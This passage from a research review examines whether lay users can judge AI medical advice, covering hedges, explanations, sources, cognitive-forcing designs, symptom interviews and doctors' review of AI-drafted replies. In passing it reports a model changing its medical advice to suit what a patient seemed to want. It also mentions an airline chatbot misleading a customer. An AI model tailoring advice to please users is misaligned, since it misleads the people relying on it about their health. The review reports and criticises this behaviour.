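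The researchers also added notes to the questions, such as a warning that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy stayed about the same, and they concluded that the models' confidence was largely unaffected by missing information. This experiment doesn't really support that conclusion, because the notes left the clinical details unchanged. The models still had everything they needed, so staying confident was arguably right.

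A second test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models chose this option much more readily than others, and some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. This test is closer to the Oxford trial, in which people left out details the chatbot needed, but its questions still contained enough information and only the right answer was missing. A better test for lay users would remove a symptom from a patient's message and see whether the model's confidence fell.

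GPT-5's result is encouraging, but newer models have replaced it, and exam questions are tidier than patients' messages. Good calibration on the exam also doesn't show how well GPT-5's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Little of the model's doubt reaches the reader

A model's confidence is useful to lay users only if the answer conveys it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary answers convey confidence. They measured three models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, while a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers then showed people each question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

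| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models could predict fairly well which of their answers were likely to be right, but readers did little better than chance at this. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the models wrote answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", at three lengths. Readers' confidence followed this wording closely. Their confidence also rose with length, although people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

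To simulate a model whose wording matched its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the two happened to agree. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately, but readers did not answer the multiple-choice questions correctly any more often.

This is probably because participants had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. They followed the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice about a rash can ask a pharmacist or a doctor instead of guessing. If they can't reach either, knowing that the advice is doubtful may not help them much.

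### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedged wording changes what people do with medical information. In September 2023, 404 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave that July, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could also use any other resources.

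One group saw the answers as they were. For two others, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. The table gives the share of answers that matched the AI's:

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
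| First-person hedges | 90% | 52% | 38 points |
| General hedges | 89% | 60% | 29 points |
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 43 points |

First-person hedges raised the share of participants' answers that were correct from 64% to 73%, seemingly by reducing overreliance without adding underreliance. However, the researchers had not planned to analyse the AI's right and wrong answers separately. General hedges had a smaller effect on accuracy that was not statistically significant.

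This result is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the 100-answer example, randomly placed flags do more harm than good. The hedges probably did better here because participants could check the answers. With first-person wording, participants said they had used their own web search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others. They were only about three or four percentage points less accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was right, and eight points more accurate when it was wrong.

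People without AI did best, and 93% of their answers drew on their own searches. But the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than one would expect from a current chatbot. With a better system, the group using AI would have found it much easier to answer correctly. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system again: the average rating fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

A few participants thought the chatbot hedged because the company wanted to avoid liability or because the system had restrictions on giving medical advice, rather than because the answer was uncertain. People who interpret hedges this way have little reason to check the answer, and a chatbot that hedges too often may encourage this interpretation.

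The exact words also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that 4% of people were willing to rely on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". In the medical search experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers. People may take "maybe" almost as advice to ignore the answer, but take "I'm not sure, but it seems" as introducing a best guess. The two experiments used different tasks, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

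### Showing uncertainty in more detail

A later experiment showed people a model's own uncertainty but found no benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. A control group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

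| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often overall. People shown the diagram searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the control group, and opened the model's links less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, it gave them a false sense of having checked, because they were no more accurate.

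The uncertainty scores may have been a poor guide to which answers were wrong, because the researchers deliberately did not select answers for the quality of the scores, and they balanced the questions between high and low uncertainty.

That alone cannot explain why random hedges helped in the earlier experiment and these displays did not. Another possible reason is how much people were already checking. Without any uncertainty display, Villavicencio and colleagues' participants said they had used their own web search for about half of the questions. The comparable figure in the 2024 experiment was 19%. A hedge can prompt people to check, but it makes less difference when they are already using a search box beside the answer.

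In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review such experiments and distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. Stated uncertainty directly affects only doubt. For it to improve health decisions, people must doubt mainly the answers that are wrong, and their doubt must lead to a check they are able to make. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking, so it is often unclear at which step a signal failed.

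### Explanations make answers more convincing

Explanations give readers something to examine, but Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) found in *Right, No Matter Why* that they mostly make advice more persuasive. They asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A supposed fact-checking AI then judged each statement true or false, and participants rated the statement again. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

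One group saw only the AI's verdicts. A second saw them with bad explanations, which were vague, irrelevant or supported the opposite verdict. A third saw them with plausible explanations from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had asked to argue both for and against every statement. Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the AI's verdict when it had no explanation, 60% when the explanation was bad and 69% when it was plausible. Among people shown bad explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice, yet many still followed it.

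By a rough calculation from the published figures, a plausible explanation raised the share of people who moved towards a wrong verdict by 17 percentage points, and the share who moved towards a right one by about 6. With only five statements of each kind, this difference could easily be due to the particular statements, but there was no sign that explanations moved people more towards right verdicts than wrong ones. Before they saw any advice, most people were right about three of the five statements on which the AI was wrong. Verdicts without explanations did not change the majority view on any of these three, while plausible explanations reversed it on all of them.

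The participants believed they were testing a tool for detecting health misinformation, so they had some reason to expect good advice. They also had little incentive to be accurate, and even a one-point shift on a 21-point scale counted as movement. Sergeeva and colleagues therefore probably overstate how readily people would act on such advice. However, these problems affected all three groups, so they do not explain the differences between them.

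*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources in one experiment. In August 2024, 308 Americans answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Some of its answers came with an explanation written by GPT-4o, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

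| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

Discernment was negative in two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided, and the wrong answers sounded more likely than the right ones.

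Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, they raised it by 11 points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, but with sources, they raised it by 7 points for right answers and 9 for wrong ones. So explanations had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources. Adding an explanation reduced this to 28%, the same as for right answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This could be harmful in medicine. Most severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, and a follow-up question might have brought out the missing advice.

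### When an explanation exposes an error

In both experiments, researchers asked a model to argue for the right answer and for the wrong one, and it produced a plausible case for each. If a model can argue equally well for either answer, its argument for one is not evidence that the answer is right.

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who asked GPT-4 about neck pain that had lasted for years and thought its suggestion of ibuprofen seemed right. A doctor watching objected to constant use of painkillers. GPT-4 could also explain in detail why painkillers were not ideal, and the patient noticed that it tended to change its advice to suit what the user seemed to want. The patient found the doctor's explanation convincing, although Du and colleagues caution that nobody had verified the doctor's claim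 about the drug. Explanations from either a model or a doctor can evidently persuade people who can't check them.

Explanations help people reject wrong answers when they contain a visible mistake. Three of the twelve explanations that GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers in the 2025 experiment contradicted themselves. In one, GPT-4o wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only certain questions had contradictory explanations, so their topics may account for some of the difference.

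Anyone can compare two population figures, but an error in an explanation of why a drug is safe with kidney disease is much harder to spot. Such an error usually contradicts a fact outside the text, so only a reader who already knows that fact can notice it. As with warnings, an explanation is more useful to most lay users if it states something they can check against their own situation, such as "this is probably a migraine because the pain came on gradually".

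### Sources help, but most people do not open them

Sources were the only feature in the 2025 experiment that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding links to answers without an explanation raised agreement by 6 points for right answers and lowered it by 10 for wrong ones. The changes were smaller for answers with an explanation, at 2 and 6 points, so explanations may weaken the benefit of sources, though the difference could be due to chance.

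The improvement was useful but small. Even with links, people answered only slightly more than half of the questions correctly, and guessing would have got half right.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Only 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. Participants were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong than when it was right. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the difference may not all be due to what they read. Even when participants opened a link, they accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, although the linked pages tended to be accurate.

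People may also overstate how much they read. In the 2024 medical search experiment, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some apparently counted reading the list of links as reading the sources, and one assumed the AI was right if the title of a link matched its answer.

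Links also make an answer look better supported, even if nobody opens them. In the 2025 experiment, adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised ratings of how well it was justified from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Several participants said that the presence of sources alone made Theta more credible, and 29 said they had gone against its answer when it gave no sources. But the presence of links is a poor sign of accuracy, because a chatbot that searches the web can attach them to almost any answer.

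### Whether the page supports the answer

The sources in the 2025 experiment were close to a best case, because all the pages were real and relevant, and the researchers found that the pages tended to be accurate. Real products have not always met that standard. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by Liu and colleagues in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made statements that the cited pages did not support. They also cite a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Both studies predate 2025, and search has improved since, so they don't show how often current chatbots make these mistakes.

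Some of these failures are easy to notice. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, broken links led some participants to conclude that the AI had made a mistake. A working link to a respected hospital's website is more dangerous if the page does not support the chatbot's claim. The hospital's reputation makes the claim more believable, and readers will discover the mismatch only if they read the page.

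Links do not always protect people against false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which interventions focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. There is even less evidence about medical advice. The 2025 experiment used general knowledge questions, and the AI answers in the two medical experiments routinely included links, so neither medical experiment could show what difference the links made.

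Sources are most likely to help when a lay user can check a claim in a few seconds. A chatbot could link to the exact passage and quote the relevant sentence, so users don't have to search through a long page. That would make unsupported claims easier to catch, but it would not reveal omissions, because every sentence in an incomplete answer can have an accurate citation. A user who reads the whole page is more likely to find what is missing than one who reads only the quoted sentence.

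## Can the conversation be designed to make people think and check?

Designers can make users think harder before they accept a chatbot's advice. Users then usually follow less of the wrong advice, but often less of the right advice too, and some dislike the effort. The evidence is stronger for having the chatbot ask about symptoms before it answers, although this improves the advice, not people's judgement of it. A separate problem is getting people to accept accurate advice that they don't welcome. In an Indian study, adding one sentence seemed to make people much more willing to accept it.

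Researchers have tested only some of these designs on health questions:

| Design | What happens | Task in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | User decides, sees the AI's suggestion, may change the decision | Choosing food |
| Delay | User waits, then sees the suggestion | Choosing food |
| Advice on request | User clicks a button to see the suggestion | Choosing food |
| Reasoning questions | AI asks the user to think about a claim or suggestion | Logic, writing, diabetes meals |
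| Withheld conclusion | AI gives its reasoning, user works out the answer | Logic, estimation |
| Highlighting | AI answers with its doubtful words shaded | Logic, estimation |
| Symptom interview | AI asks questions, user replies, AI suggests causes | People's own symptoms |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept advice. The idea was already familiar in medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on AI advice with 199 adults in the United States.

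Participants looked at photos of meals. In each, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI, not an LLM, identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them:

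| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient across all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage from wrong suggestions. But people did no better across all the meals, which implies that forcing also made them reject some right suggestions. By a rough calculation, the share who accepted a right suggestion fell from about 72% to 67%. Discernment would then have risen from about 8 points to 19, a modest improvement.

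Participants could also catch the AI's mistake by looking carefully at the photo, because the AI had missed something visible in it. Most patients can't check an answer this way. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact has nothing similar to look at, and may have no first answer to commit to.

People often abandon an answer after seeing an AI's suggestion, even if they have already committed to it. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, they gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had originally got right (46%), about the same rate at which they corrected wrong answers when the AI was right (200 of 481, or 42%).

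Buçinca and colleagues found that users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The differences in trust and willingness to use the system were often not significant. But participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings might choose a less safe one.

The researchers also concluded that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. For everyone else, the figures were 3% and 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. If only the choice of ingredient is counted, both groups did much better with forcing, going from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9%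 to 26% among the others.

Most of this evidence concerns single decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in longer AI conversations.

### Replies that ask the user to reason

A chatbot can also make its point by asking a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. Some got an AI's explanation of the logic, some got the same information as a question, and some got no help. Those who got questions were best at spotting flawed statements. The MIT Media Lab, where the study was done, says in a project summary that questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

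The experiment shows that questions can convey good advice, but it didn't test whether they help people resist bad advice, because the AI was always right. Questions can also mislead. If a chatbot asks someone with chest pain whether they have lifted anything heavy lately, they may assume they have pulled a muscle.

In the diabetes study, questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not make them significantly more accurate, and neither did asking them to state their own confidence. With only 18 people per design, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

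The kind of question people are asked may affect how much they over-rely on AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some had to identify what the plan assumed, and others had to consider what would happen if one step changed. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding, but participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

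Asking about assumptions might work well for medical advice, because patients can check many of them against their own situation. Before recommending ibuprofen, a chatbot could say it is assuming that the user is not pregnant, has no kidney disease and takes no blood thinners, and ask whether that is correct.

### Withholding the answer or highlighting doubtful words

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs on 400 Americans. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again.

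A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red shading on words about which GPT-4o was less certain. For the fourth, GPT-4o argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out which option it supported. The table shows how often people switched to GPT-4o's answer on the logic questions when they had first chosen a different one:

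| Design | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three designs reduced overreliance, but withholding the answer and highlighting also seemed to make people reject more right advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the right and wrong advice people followed (p = 0.04).

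This is a surprisingly good result for a one-line disclaimer, but there are reasons to doubt it. It was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of this kind, it came from two logic questions, and it did not recur with the jars. Participants were also told not to consult other sources, so the disclaimer can only have made them reconsider the argument in front of them.

Withholding the answer worked badly in the jar task. GPT-4o explained its method but left out the last calculation. Relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, participants spent almost twice as long on the advice as the control group did. In the control group, people moved more than halfway towards GPT-4o's estimate 80% of the time when it was better than their own and 61% of the time when it was not. Among those who had to finish the calculation themselves, both figures were 45%, so they were no more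 likely to follow GPT-4o when its estimate was better than theirs. Perhaps they decided whether the calculation was worth doing without considering whether the method was sound.

Participants rated the advice as less helpful when any of the three designs was used, and highlighting also made them think it was less accurate. Bo and colleagues point out that answering alone first is a kind of cognitive forcing. The experiment therefore shows what the designs add to that step, and their effects might differ for someone who asks a chatbot straight away.

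Withholding the conclusion makes sense for a student who is supposed to learn something, but a patient with chest pain needs to hear immediately that they should call an ambulance. Delays and reflective questions cause the same problem, so a medical chatbot that uses any of these techniques would have to recognise emergencies and give the advice without delay.

### Sending people to a second source

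A chatbot could follow its answer with the claim that most needs checking and where to check it. The user would then compare the two sources before acting. Few people learn how reliable a chatbot is unless they see correct answers, which a second source can provide.

Blanchard and colleagues consider this problem for chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a hospital's medical assistant. People may assume that the hospital has already checked what its chatbot tells them, especially if the hospital advertises the chatbot as reliable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, an airline's chatbot misled a customer even though another page of the airline's website had the correct information. The tribunal held the airline responsible. A correct page evidently does not protect people who have no reason to look for it or to believe it over the chatbot.

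The studies covered in their review suggest that a prompt to check a second source should be specific, though the review did not test such a prompt itself. In one trial, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, telling people in which situations an AI tended to fail helped them find its errors on three kinds of task.

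Checking also has to be easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A user can compare a dose with the leaflet in the medicine box in a minute, but checking a diagnosis may require an examination. A pharmacist or doctor is often the useful second source for a diagnosis, and the chatbot could help by writing out the question to ask.

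Finally, people can check and still get it wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted false information in an LLM's replies to 77 people. Those who relied heavily on the LLM tended to copy whole paragraphs, and sometimes hesitated over false statements but accepted them without a successful check.

### Chatbots that ask before they advise

None of these designs helps much when the model has too little information, as often happened in the Oxford trial. Even a user who thinks hard about the answer can't tell which symptom would have changed it.

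In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), the physicians who graded chatbot answers counted failing to ask a necessary question as a category of fault. In one example, a parent wrote about a child who had passed out during a sporting event, and the chatbot failed to ask about signs of a heart problem.

*Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that six of 15 people who used chatbots for health information worried about leaving out something important. Four used the questions doctors had asked them in the past as a checklist. The checklist is sensible, but it works only for people who have had such appointments and remember them, so it is better for the chatbot to ask the questions.

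*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies by Google researchers in which a total of 163 people discussed their own health questions with an AI. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering to one that answered immediately. One said the version that asked questions first was more like talking to a doctor.

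In the second study, the chatbot included questions within its long answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. Some did not notice the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then moved the answer to a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation.

The last study compared this version with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 130 participants found the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation. Their conversations with it about the cause of symptoms were longer, at 5.0 turns compared with 3.3. But they had no clear preference about which was easier to use or which they would choose next time. The two versions differed in both layout and behaviour, so the study cannot separate the effects of each. It also did not measure whether the answers were right.

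A much larger Google experiment did measure accuracy. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. With one chatbot, users led the conversation, as in an ordinary chat. Two chatbots worked through a doctor's usual questions, such as where the pain is, when it started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. All five ended with a list of possible causes.

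Clinicians checked 517 cases in which the user had also reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. That diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions in 78% of cases when the chatbot asked the standard questions and 72% when it chose its own, but the difference was not significant. All four interviewing chatbots were significantly more accurate than the one that let users lead, by an average of 27.57% according to Breda and colleagues. The user-led chatbot's accuracy was therefore roughly 59% if that figure is relative, or 47% if it means percentage points.

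This is the best evidence for any of these designs, because the participants had real symptoms and the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. But only 13,917 of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation. If the interviews put off people with vague or complicated complaints, the remaining cases would have been easier to diagnose. The participants also reported their providers' diagnoses themselves, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

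The experiment did not test what people did with the advice. A list of five possible causes leaves the user to choose among them, and participants in the Oxford trial chose poorly. A good interview therefore needs to end with a clear recommendation about what to do next.

Breda and colleagues say that all major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT now asks more follow-up questions, but that doesn't mean it completes an interview before suggesting a cause.

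### When people prefer the wrong advice

A chatbot can have all the information it needs, give accurate advice, and still fail because the user expected something else. In India, doctors often prescribe antibiotics for viral infections and give injections that patients don't need, so a chatbot that follows medical guidelines may seem to offer too little.

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, tested this in July 2024 with 200 adults at a large institution in Bangalore, including engineers, drivers and kitchen staff. The first 100 read pairs of chats about a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in each pair made the same correct diagnosis. One recommended treatment that followed guidelines, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other overprescribed, recommending antibiotics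 for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

Of these participants, 54% preferred the overprescribing chatbot in at least two of the three cases. This did not differ significantly from an even split, so it does not support the paper's claim that most users reject accurate advice. The difference by education was much clearer. Among people without a degree, 28% preferred the accurate chatbot, compared with 64% of those with one.

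Many participants expected to get a treatment from a consultation. One participant, told that they needed only rest, asked, "why would I take time from work and go to the doctor?" Some called the overprescribing chatbot smarter or more empathetic, although the conversations were nearly identical up to the treatment.

The researchers then added a sentence to the accurate advice, acknowledging the treatment people expected and explaining why it was not the best choice. For the cold, they added that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. Among another 100 participants, 85% preferred the accurate chatbot with this sentence, and 2% chose the overprescribing chatbot in all three cases, compared with 23% of the first group.

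This resembles a design that Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested on 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their AI predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. These explanations made people better at deciding without help than ordinary explanations did, and people's decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

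The Indian result probably overstates what the sentence would achieve in practice. Participants were not ill themselves and judged the chats of invented patients. The sentence also alerted them to a mistake in the competing chat, and a patient at home would get no such alert. In the diarrhoea case, it said that antidiarrhoeal drugs are not recommended for children under two, while the other chatbot prescribed one to a child of 18 months.

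The study also can't show that the sentence improved discernment, because the overprescribing chatbot gave no such sentence. It could have claimed just as smoothly that rest eases the symptoms but antibiotics treat the cause. In Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment, plausible explanations moved people towards wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

Not everyone wanted the extra information. Some participants preferred short instructions, which reminded them of their own doctors, and one said it was hard to weigh up facts while in pain. The explanation reduced the gap in acceptance between education levels, but people with less education were still more likely than others to choose the overprescribing chatbot.

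### When persuasive wording is legitimate

Raghunath and colleagues ask whether technology should try to change what patients expect from medical care. Their sentence about antibiotics is fairly easy to defend because it is true and gives people a relevant reason. Someone who learned that the researchers had added it to change people's minds would still have that reason. But a user who accepts advice because the chatbot flattered them by praising their question would lose that reason on learning why it did so.

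Persuasion can mislead without stating anything false. A chatbot that mentions the side effects of antibiotics but not those of the drug it recommends steers the user by omission. Legitimate wording would also include the facts that count against the advice, at least when they could change a reasonable person's decision.

Persuasion meant to help can still do harm if the advice is wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 85 times in 100, and more persuasive wording makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any answer. For every 100 answers, that wording leads to 8.5 more helpful actions and 1.5 more harmful ones. If the chatbot is right 95 times in 100, the figures are 9.5 and 0.5. The case for persuasion gets stronger as models improve, but it also depends on how much harm the remaining errors do. A chatbot should be most persuasive when the evidence is strong and delay is dangerous,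 as when someone with signs of a stroke wants to wait until morning to get help.

The chatbot should be more restrained when the right choice depends on the patient's circumstances. One participant in Bangalore said medication was necessary because of pressure to return to work. This is not a good medical reason to take antibiotics for a cold, but repeating the guideline would not help much with that pressure. The chatbot could suggest something to relieve the symptoms, say how long the cold is likely to last, and leave the decision to the patient.

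## Can review by a clinician catch the errors?

Clinicians catch some of the errors in AI medical advice, but in one simulation doctors missed about two thirds of the serious mistakes in replies that AI had drafted for them. There are also too few clinicians to check everything. Spending one minute on each person who asks ChatGPT about health would take about 96,000 full-time clinicians. Review is more practical in clinics, for prescriptions, and for cases that a system can recognise as dangerous.

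Because lay readers are poor judges of accuracy, Shekar and colleagues want medical professionals to take part when AI gives medical advice.

### When the clinician steps in

Many American clinics use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a doctor edits each draft before sending it. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

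In other services, the chatbot talks to the patient directly and a clinician checks the result. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. In some, patients get a prescription only after a physician has reviewed it. At Alan Health, a physician must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. Google has also tried a stricter arrangement in simulations, where its chatbot AMIE interviews the patient but gives its diagnosis and plan only to the overseeing doctor.

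A clinician can also watch the conversation live and stop it if something goes wrong. This takes the most time, because each chat needs a clinician from beginning to end.

A doctor who edits a draft reply can remove a mistake before the patient sees it. Once the patient has read the reply, the doctor can only correct the mistake, and the patient may already have acted on the advice.

### Planted errors in drafted replies

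The most direct test of whether doctors catch errors is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics, one had a typing error in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

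The PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 doctors would catch the errors in four faulty AI drafts. On average the doctors missed two thirds of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed any given error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% rated the drafts as trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

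Only five doctors flagged the ketoacidosis, although the child had textbook signs of it. Primary care doctors know this condition, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. One cause the researchers suggest is that a plausible answer stops people from looking for alternatives. A doctor who starts from the draft may only ask whether it sounds reasonable, instead of working out from the message what could be wrong with the child. Judging the reply this way, much as a lay reader would, makes omissions hard to notice.

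The experiment was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. No comparison group of doctors wrote replies without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the same mistakes doctors would have made on their own. The error rate, four in 18, was probably higher than a good current model would produce, but that doesn't necessarily make the result too pessimistic. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, and rarer errors could reduce vigilance further.

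Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to send drafts as they are. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. These edits don't show that the doctors caught errors, because the drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies and some of the editing may only have shortened them.

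Careful review also takes up much of the time a draft is meant to save. Time savings in the pilots were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, which concluded that editing AI replies may take longer than writing new ones. A busy doctor can save time by checking less, and *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* warns that reviewers tend to trust AI drafts too much and perform worse under real workloads.

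The patient may also have less reason to question an error that the doctor missed. California doesn't require an AI label on messages that a doctor has reviewed, so wrong advice could reach a patient there with no sign that AI wrote it.

### Doctors who leave out good advice

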